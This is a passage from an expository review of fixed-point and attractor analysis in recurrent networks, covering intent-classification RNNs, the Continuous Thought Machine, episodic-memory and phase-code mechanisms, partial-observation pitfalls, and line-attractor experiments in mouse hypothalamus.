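Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, found a less regular structure in networks they trained to classify short commands by the user's intent, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. Their main dataset, SNIPS, has about 14,500 sentences, spread almost evenly over seven intents.

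The simplex rule predicts six dimensions for seven categories. With 20 recurrent units, four dimensions contained 95% of the variance in a plain network and a GRU, and five did in an LSTM. The number varied with the network's design and size.

This is consistent with the reasoning behind the rule, because a network needs N − 1 dimensions to keep all the relative scores but can identify the winning category with fewer. For example, seven readout vectors that point to the corners of a heptagon can separate seven clusters in a plane.

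Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues then searched for fixed points from more than 25,000 starting states, with the input at zero and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ for q:

| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one repelling direction | Other saddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of these networks has an attractor for each of the seven intents. The three-bit flip-flop network had exactly one attractor per memory because it had to hold each answer for an unlimited time. An intent network's state only has to be in the right region when the sentence ends, and sentences can be as short as "Play twenties on Groove Shark". The final states still formed seven compact clusters, each in the direction of the corresponding readout vector.

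The lists may also be incomplete. Bounded networks such as these have an odd number of fixed points if none is marginal, which is the parity rule used to find gaps in the flip-flop network's list. The list for the 10-unit GRU has 12 points, so the search either missed at least one or counted a slow point that is not fixed. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that sentences pass through a hierarchy of saddles on their way to a cluster, but they did not check whether trajectories slow down near the saddles or test the idea in any other way.

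They also trained a 64-unit GRU on ATIS, a set of questions about air travel in which 74% of the examples belong to a single intent. It reached 93.7% accuracy across 16 intents but failed completely on some of them. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.97 for questions about flights and 0 for questions about meals, which had only six training examples.

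To find out why, they measured how well the final states for each intent separate from the others, and how closely the readout vector points to the centre of those states. For separation they used the silhouette score, which is near 1 for a distinct cluster and negative if the states lie closer to another cluster:

| Intent | Separation | Alignment with readout | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
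| Flight number | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Aircraft | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Meal | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The states for flight numbers form a distinct cluster, but the readout is poorly aligned with it. The states for aircraft form a poor cluster, which a well-aligned readout partly makes up for. Retraining only the readout might therefore help with flight numbers but probably not with meals. These scores are rough because the test set has just eight questions about flight numbers and six about meals. The diagnosis also does not use fixed points, which Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues report only for SNIPS.

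### Feeding a network its own output

A network that processes images need not be recurrent to have fixed points. An autoencoder takes an image as input and produces an image of the same size, and training makes the output as close as possible to the input. Feeding the output back in as the next input turns it into a discrete-time recurrent network,

x(t+1) = f(x(t))

where f is the whole autoencoder and the state x is an image. If the autoencoder reproduces a training image exactly, that image is a fixed point. It is a memory only if it also passes the stability test for discrete time.

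Perfect reconstruction does not guarantee this. Suppose each "image" is a single number, and the training examples are −1 and 1. Three functions reproduce both examples without error:

| Autoencoder f(x) | Slope at the examples | Result of starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | stays at 0.5 |
| (3x − x³)/2 | 0 | 0.69, 0.87, 0.98, … towards 1 |
| x³ | 3 | 0.125, 0.002, … towards 0 |

The first function copies every input and stores none of the examples. The second turns both examples into attractors and repairs a damaged input. The third makes the examples unstable, and its only attractor is 0, which was not an example. The training error is zero in all three cases, so to see whether a network has stored its examples, one has to check the eigenvalues or run it from damaged images.

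The same reasoning applies to a language model that runs one set of layers repeatedly on a text. With the text fixed, those layers are the update F, and the model's internal state may converge, cycle or drift. If it converges, further repetitions will not change the answer, but the answer can still be wrong, just as a Hopfield network can settle in a spurious state. Convergence also does not explain how the layers arrived at the answer.

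### A fixed point that moves at every step

The Continuous Thought Machine (Darlow et al., 2025) is a recurrent network that processes a fixed image over a series of internal steps, called ticks. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) analysed the version released for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. This version has 4,096 neurons and runs for 50 ticks, and it correctly classified 72% of the paper's sample of 1,000 images.

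An ordinary image network first converts the picture into 196 feature vectors, which then stay fixed. At every tick, attention selects a mixture of these features, and the neurons combine it with their current and recent activity. For selected pairs of neurons, the recurrent network keeps a running average of the product of their activities. It computes its answer from these averages rather than from the current state. The averages serve as a memory of the whole run and also guide attention.

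This memory changes at every tick, so the network has no single update rule to analyze for fixed points. Hannagan therefore froze everything at a given tick except the neurons' current state, then applied the resulting update repeatedly. He did this at 12 ticks for each of 256 images, and the state converged to a fixed point in 3,055 of the 3,072 cases.

All these fixed points were stable. The largest modulus among a Jacobian's eigenvalues, called its spectral radius, had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95. At the median value, each tick eventually shrinks a small disturbance to 15% of its previous size. In a test on 64 images, all 3,456 runs from random states or from other images' states reached the same fixed point as the run from the network's own state. This is good evidence, though not proof, that each frozen update has only one attractor.

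In normal operation, the network takes only one step towards each fixed point before the fixed point moves. The state's average distance was 5.9 from the previous tick's fixed point, but 41.4 from the current tick's fixed point.

A short calculation reproduces these numbers. Suppose that the fixed point moves a distance v per tick in a straight line and that each update leaves a fraction c of the distance to it. If d is the distance that remains after an update, then d = c(d + v), so

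d = cv/(1 − c)

Hannagan measured a median movement of v = 37 per tick and, for these images, a median spectral radius of c = 0.14. With these values, the formula gives a distance of 6.0 from the previous fixed point and 43 from the current one. The strong attraction therefore explains the delay of one tick, but not why the fixed points move as they do, which Hannagan leaves open.

The attraction itself comes from the network's design, not from training. The median spectral radius was 0.05 in an entirely untrained control network and 0.24 in a control with trained image features but untrained recurrent connections.

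Training mainly changed what happens before a disturbance dies out. Take the matrix

| | Displacement 1 | Displacement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next displacement 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Next displacement 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Both eigenvalues are 0.1, yet the displacement (0, 1) first grows to (3, 0.1), then shrinks to (0.6, 0.01) and (0.09, 0.001). Matrices that can do this are *non-normal*, meaning their eigenvectors are not perpendicular to each other. One update stretched the most sensitive direction by a median factor of 3.2 in the trained network, but stretched no direction in the untrained network. It is unknown what this temporary growth contributes to classification. Hannagan found that it does not explain the waves of activity that travel across the neurons.

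The path of the fixed points is largely the same for every image. The average path accounts for 77% of their squared movement per tick, and an image's category appears as a sideways shift from that path. A linear classifier identified the correct category out of 50 in 82% of cases using the first fixed point alone. But it reached 75% using the average of the image features, so much of the category information is present before the recurrent part of the network begins.

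The network also looks at mostly the same sequence of places across images. When Hannagan guided attention at each tick with the signal from a different image, accuracy fell only from 72% to 68%. When he used the first tick's signal at every tick, accuracy fell to 48%.

Two smaller models, trained on handwritten digits and on 10 categories of small photographs, also had a stable fixed point at each tick, with median spectral radii of 0.10 and 0.07. But their updates rarely stretched any direction, and changing the attention signal had almost no effect on accuracy. All the ImageNet results come from one trained network, so other networks of the same size may differ.

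These fixed points do not store memories the way a Hopfield network's attractors do. The spectral radius is 0.15, so less than 1% of a typical disturbance remains after three ticks. Each frozen update also has only one attractor. Anything the network retains for longer must be in the running averages or the recent activity.

Hannagan confirmed that the averages matter by changing the states that went into them. When he fed the same states into the memory in random order, final accuracy stayed at 72%. When he held the state constant after tick 4 and let the memory go on averaging, final accuracy dropped from 73% to 28%, although the network's confidence in its answers was even higher than usual. The answer depends on the range of states along the path, so a network that stops at one of them can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

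## Testing the explanation, and where it fails

A search that minimises q nearly always returns some points, whether or not the network needs them. Before those points count as an explanation of a memory, an analyst should show four things:

1. The network's state comes close to the points while it performs the task.
2. A model built from them predicts how the network responds to inputs that played no part in building the model.
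3. A push across a predicted boundary changes which memory the network retrieves, and an equally large push that stays on one side does not.
4. Removing the direction that supposedly holds the memory abolishes it, and removing a random direction does not.

### Which points does the network use?

*Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors* (Xu and Barak, 2020) presents a way to measure whether slow points matter for a task. Xu and Barak trained networks of 512 units on the movements of an agent that senses only the eight cells around it in a square room. Some networks learned to keep track of the agent's position, and others learned to remember which wall it had last touched.

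The agent never stands still, so there is no natural constant input for the fixed-point search. Xu and Barak gave the network the average of its four movement signals, started it from states it had visited, and let it run for m steps to reach what they called relaxed states. They then estimated the agent's position on new trajectories from the 15 nearest relaxed states. If the relaxed states support the computation, the estimate should be accurate.

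This held until m reached about 25. After that, accuracy fell because the states were converging to what Xu and Barak call "irrelevant fixed points". The network evidently works on a surface of slow points and does not use the few places where the drift along that surface ends. A search with a very strict tolerance would find those places and miss the surface, so a point with a smaller q is not always more relevant.

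Defenders of the method can reply that this is an argument for using slow points, and that researchers can choose them with Xu and Barak's own procedure. A fixed point can also explain a network's behavior without the network's state coming close to it. The state of the sine-wave network, for example, never reaches the fixed points that explain its frequencies.

### Predicting, pushing and removing

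A prediction is most informative when the new input drives the state somewhere it has not been before. *CORNN* (2023) describes an algorithm that quickly fits a recurrent network to recorded activity, and tests it on a simulated network that holds a memory in a cycle-like attractor. The fit used only a sample of the original network's units, and the fitted network's time constants did not quite match the original's. It still reproduced the observed units' responses to a distracting input that was absent from training.

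Sussillo and Barak's growing pulse in the flip-flop network is a good example of a boundary test, but adding a control push parallel to the boundary would make such a test stronger. In the two-variable system with attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½), the state (0.3, −0.2) lies about 0.12 from the boundary. A push of 0.15 straight at the boundary sends the state to (−1, −½), whereas a push of 0.15 parallel to it still lets the state settle at (1, ½). If both pushes switched the memory, the predicted boundary would be wrong.

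Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's sentiment network passed a removal test of this kind, but they removed the directions involved in processing "not" and "very" rather than the line that holds the running total.

Silencing units shows where a network keeps information but not how. If units pass a signal along a chain, silencing one of them also destroys the memory, even though the chain has no attractor.

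### Memories that never come to rest

In the *repeat-copy* task, a network reads a series of vectors and then outputs them repeatedly in the same order. *Episodic Memory Theory of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann, 2023) proposes that trained networks solve it with a set of slots, one per vector. A slot is a set of directions in the state space, not a group of units. At each step, the network copies the contents of each slot into the one before it, and the contents of the first slot into the last. It reads its output from the last slot.

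With three slots that hold one number each, the state evolves like this:

(a, b, c) → (b, c, a) → (c, a, b) → (a, b, c)

The network stores all three numbers for as long as it runs, but its state stays constant only if a = b = c. Its fixed points are therefore exactly the states in which the three numbers are equal, so there is no order to store.

The eigenvalues of this update have modulus 1 and angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. In general, s slots of d numbers give s evenly spaced angles with d eigenvalues at each. For 12 vectors of 5 numbers, there are 60 eigenvalues, five at each multiple of 30 degrees. Karuvally and colleagues trained a network on this version of the task, and the eigenvalues of its weight matrix that had modulus 1 or more matched the prediction. Only the five eigenvalues at 0 degrees correspond to directions in which the state can stay constant.

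A longer version, *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), covers four tasks and 20 random starts for each training setting. Where the networks performed well, the average difference between the learned and predicted angles was usually about 0.01 radians or less. In one setting, 64-unit networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer dimensions than the theory requires, so the comparison was impossible.

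Karuvally and colleagues argue that linearising around fixed points becomes intractable when many directions fail to converge. The eigenvalues show how fast each direction rotates, but not which slot holds which item. But their own circuit is also a linear model, and they suggest finding a fixed point first to obtain it for a nonlinear network. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which axes to use after linearising.

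*Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) similarly proposes that waves of activity could act as a register where the network writes one input after another. It acknowledges that many researchers consider such waves a by-product with no function.

A cycle can also store information in its timing. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), networks receive pulses that stand for 0, 1 or 2 and must add them in modular arithmetic. In some of the trained networks, the state moves around a loop, and each pulse shifts it forwards or backwards by a nearly constant amount, regardless of when the pulse arrives. If a 1 shifts the state by a third of a cycle, three of them bring it back to where it would have been without any input, as counting modulo 3 requires. The network stores the sum as this difference in phase,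 which a fixed point inside the loop cannot hold because it has no phase.

A phase memory can still be treated as a ring attractor. If the analyst samples the state once per period, every point on the loop returns to itself, so the loop becomes a ring of fixed points with an eigenvalue of 1 along it. But the analyst has to find the cycle and its period first, which minimising q does not do.

Finding a network's attractor doesn't explain a memory that disappears once the network reaches it. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a network that holds information about a first signal in an oscillation as it approaches a limit cycle, then loses that information when it reaches the cycle. During training, the approach became slower as accuracy improved.

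### The same sequence from two mechanisms

A recording of a single trial may not show whether a network uses a cycle or slow points. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained a rank-2 network of 100 units to stay silent for 75 milliseconds and then respond for 10. The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step:

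| Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | failed to learn the task |
| 0.01 | a limit cycle |
| 0.0001 | slow points |

In both successful cases, the units became active one after another during the trial. The networks differed only after the trial, when the one with the cycle repeated the sequence and the one with slow points settled into constant activity. A network can also change its mechanism as it learns. In one training run, a line of slow points formed, then bent, and then became a cycle. A small change to the task, such as requiring silence after the response, can also change which mechanism the network learns.

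Kurtkaya and colleagues derive scaling laws for how the highest learning rate at which a network can still learn depends on the delay. They trained about 80,000 networks, and the results matched these laws within the error bars. Networks had little or no trouble with a version of the task that required no delay.

The earlier system with a slow point suggests why the length of the delay matters so much. Its state takes about 2π/√a units of time to pass the slow point, where a is a parameter that training would have to adjust. At a = 0.01, raising a by 0.0001 shortens the passage from 62.8 to 62.5. At a = 0.0001, the same change shortens it from 628 to 444. A training step that hardly affects a short delay can therefore make a long one very inaccurate.

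In an artificial network, you can easily tell the two mechanisms apart by running the network past the end of the trial. Kurtkaya and colleagues doubt that this test would work in a brain, because its functional connections can reorganise between the start and the end of a trial. Some of the memory networks that Ghazizadeh and Ching trained also ended up in cycles, so cycles aren't unique to this task.

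### Inputs that move the memory

A fixed point found without input shows that a network can hold a memory while it receives no input, but not that the memory will survive the next input. Memories stored in separate attractors survive any input below the switching threshold. A ring attractor has no such threshold, so even a weak input can shift the memory.

In the ring of tanh units at gain 2, the bump of activity is about 2.3 high. Suppose an input of strength 0.5 points 90 degrees away from the stored direction. The connections and the leak cancel on the ring, so the input alone moves the state. The stored direction begins to turn at 0.5/2.3 radians, or about 12 degrees, per unit of time. While the input lasts, the only stable state is a bump that points in the input's direction.

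Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, studied this problem in networks that had to remember a direction. Networks trained without distractors had an average error below 10 degrees, but they performed poorly when a second, irrelevant direction appeared during the delay. They made more errors when the distractor was far from the remembered direction than when it was near, whereas monkeys showed the opposite pattern.

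Networks trained with distractors learned to resist them. Between the cue and the end of the delay, most of their units changed their preferred direction. The distractor still arrived through the same weights, but by then the units it reached represented scattered directions, so its effects largely cancelled. In one network, the input was 45% as strong as the recurrent connections when the cue arrived, but only about 2% as strong at the end of the delay.

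Zahorodnii and colleagues also built four networks by hand, all around a ring attractor:

- In one, the memory inhibits the units that let the input in.
- In another, the recurrent connections are much stronger than the input.
- The third shifts the units' preferred directions at random.
- The fourth reverses them in just under half of the units.

All four performed about as well as the trained networks. Finding a ring of fixed points in the absence of input would therefore not show which protection a network uses, or whether it has any. A combination of gating and reversal best fitted recordings from MST, a visual area in macaques.

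Defenders can answer that the analyst should repeat the search for each input or, as Hannagan did, freeze the network at successive moments. Freezing the network also requires tracking the distance between its state and the moving fixed point.

### A line attractor that isn't there

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but neuroscientists usually record a small fraction of a circuit, fit a model to that fraction, and analyse the model's fixed points. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) reports a line attractor in mice on the basis of such a model.

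Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on two simulated circuits that add up an input over time, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. One circuit is a true line attractor. In the other, activity passes along a chain in which no part sustains itself. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well.

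To decide whether a fit contains a line attractor, they used a score from Nair and colleagues, the base-2 logarithm of the longest time constant divided by the second longest. A score above 1 means that the slowest mode lasts more than twice as long as the next, which Nair and colleagues took as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both fits scored above 6, which corresponds to a ratio of more than 64. The chain's true time constants are all equal, so its score should have been 0.

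The smallest possible chain shows where the error comes from:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + noise
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + noise

Both true time constants are 1. If we record only x₁ and fit dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ax₁ + noise to a long recording, the best value of a is the covariance of x₁ and x₂ divided by the variance of x₁. For noise of unit strength, the covariance is ¼ and the variance is ¾, so a = ⅓ and the fitted time constant is 1/(1 − a) = 1.5. The time constant is too long because the fit treats drive from the hidden unit as x₁ driving itself. If we record only the last unit of a longer chain, the same calculation gives a time constant of about 11 for 100 units and 36 for 1,000.

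A model with five latent variables can reproduce a long memory only with a slow mode, because a chain of five units holds a memory for only a few time constants. The standard practice of choosing the smallest number of latent variables that explains the data makes this problem worse.

Fits to low-rank networks can be just as misleading. Qian and colleagues constructed a linear rank-2 network in which m₁ and m₂ are orthogonal to n₁ and n₂, so all its eigenvalues are 0 and no activity sustains itself. The model fitted to 5% of its neurons had a line attractor, and the model fitted to a similar rank-3 network had a plane attractor. With tanh units, fits to networks without any attractor of this kind contained false cycles and fixed points. All four fitting methods they tried, including CORNN, got the attractors wrong.

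This is consistent with the successful test of CORNN, because the network in that test really had an attractor. Qian and colleagues likewise recovered true line attractors from 5% of the neurons, and proved that partial recording does not lengthen the time constants of networks with symmetric weights. The worry is therefore mainly about false positives. A circuit with a line attractor should produce a fitted line attractor, but a chain can produce one too.

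### Tests with known answers

Researchers tested several methods from 2026 in the same way, by fitting a model to a simulated circuit and comparing the result with the circuit's true dynamics. Jamkhandi and colleagues fitted their model to the activity of a network trained on a memory task, with an R² of 0.94. The model's fixed points were arranged similarly to the original network's, with a central point and an approximate ring of points for the remembered directions. In a related test with oscillating inputs, the eigenvalues of their low-rank model spread out as the input frequency rose, as they should. A full-rank version did not show this, although full-rank fits had also reproduced activity well.

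Knowing some of the wiring also helps. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish in which one population of neurons drives another. An unconstrained model largely missed this connection and accounted for the second population's activity by feedback within that population, the same mistake as in the two-unit chain. When pushed into a saturated state, the model oscillated and decayed at the wrong rate. A second model, given a list of the connections between the populations but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of signs and strengths and relaxed almost exactly as the true circuit did.

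Another remedy is to interfere with the circuit while recording it. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) tests this on simulated systems with two attractors, one attractor or a line attractor. The models recovered the hidden state better when they had more interventions, and when the interventions varied in strength and came at irregular times. Running a model forward on its own was also a better test of whether it had found the true state than checking how well it reconstructed the data. The theory behind the method assumes interventions that completely override a variable's past, which is hard to achieve in experiments on neurons.

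### Stimulating a line attractor in mice

Researchers have to perturb a circuit to find out whether it generates its own slow activity. In a recording, neurons that only follow a slow input from elsewhere would look much the same. This limit applies even to the large recordings that the review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) praises for making attractor dynamics directly visible.

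Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, did this in the part of the mouse hypothalamus where Nair and colleagues had reported a line attractor. Mice with their heads held in place cannot fight, but similar activity appears when they watch other mice fight. Vinograd and colleagues fitted a model to it and found a slow dimension, the supposed line, and a fast one. After removing the other mice, they used light to activate five neurons at a time, in pulses of two seconds with 20 seconds between them:

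| Neurons stimulated | Effect on the state |
|---|---|
| Five that contribute most to the slow dimension | each pulse moved it further along the line, up to the third |
| Five that contribute most to the fast dimension | it left the line and returned close to where it had been |
| The slow group, then the fast group | it returned to its new place on the line, not to the start |
| Neurons that contribute to neither | no movement along either dimension |

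The third row is the most convincing, because a single attractor with slow decay would not explain why the state returns to different places. Neurons that the light had not targeted also added up the pulses, which suggests that the memory involves connections between neurons, not just slow processes inside each one. Across eight mice, differences in the strength of these connections accounted for 87% of the variance in how long the slow activity lasted.

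*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* adds a test of whether a fitted model can predict how the network responds to a disturbance. The researchers briefly inhibited the network in female mice, and its activity then returned to the nearest point on the line attractor. The model predicted these returns even though it was fitted without the data from during and just after the inhibition.

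These experiments do not entirely rule out a chain, since stimulating neurons early in the chain would also produce activity that outlasts the pulse. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to aim the stimulation to tell a chain from a line attractor. Vinograd and colleagues' stimulation also caused no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, so it shows that the circuit can hold a value but not that the animal uses it.

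The results suggest that slow synapses could answer the objection that line attractors need finely tuned weights. The slow activity lasted roughly 50 to 200 seconds. In simulations by Vinograd and colleagues, networks with ordinary fast synapses could not sustain activity that long at the measured density of connections, but networks with synapses that act for about 20 seconds could. For a single linear unit that drives itself with strength w, the memory lasts 1/(1 − w) times as long as the unit's own time constant. For the memory to last 50 to 200 seconds, a unit with a time constant of 0.1 seconds needs w between 0.998 and 0.9995, while a unit with a time constant of 20 seconds can have w anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.
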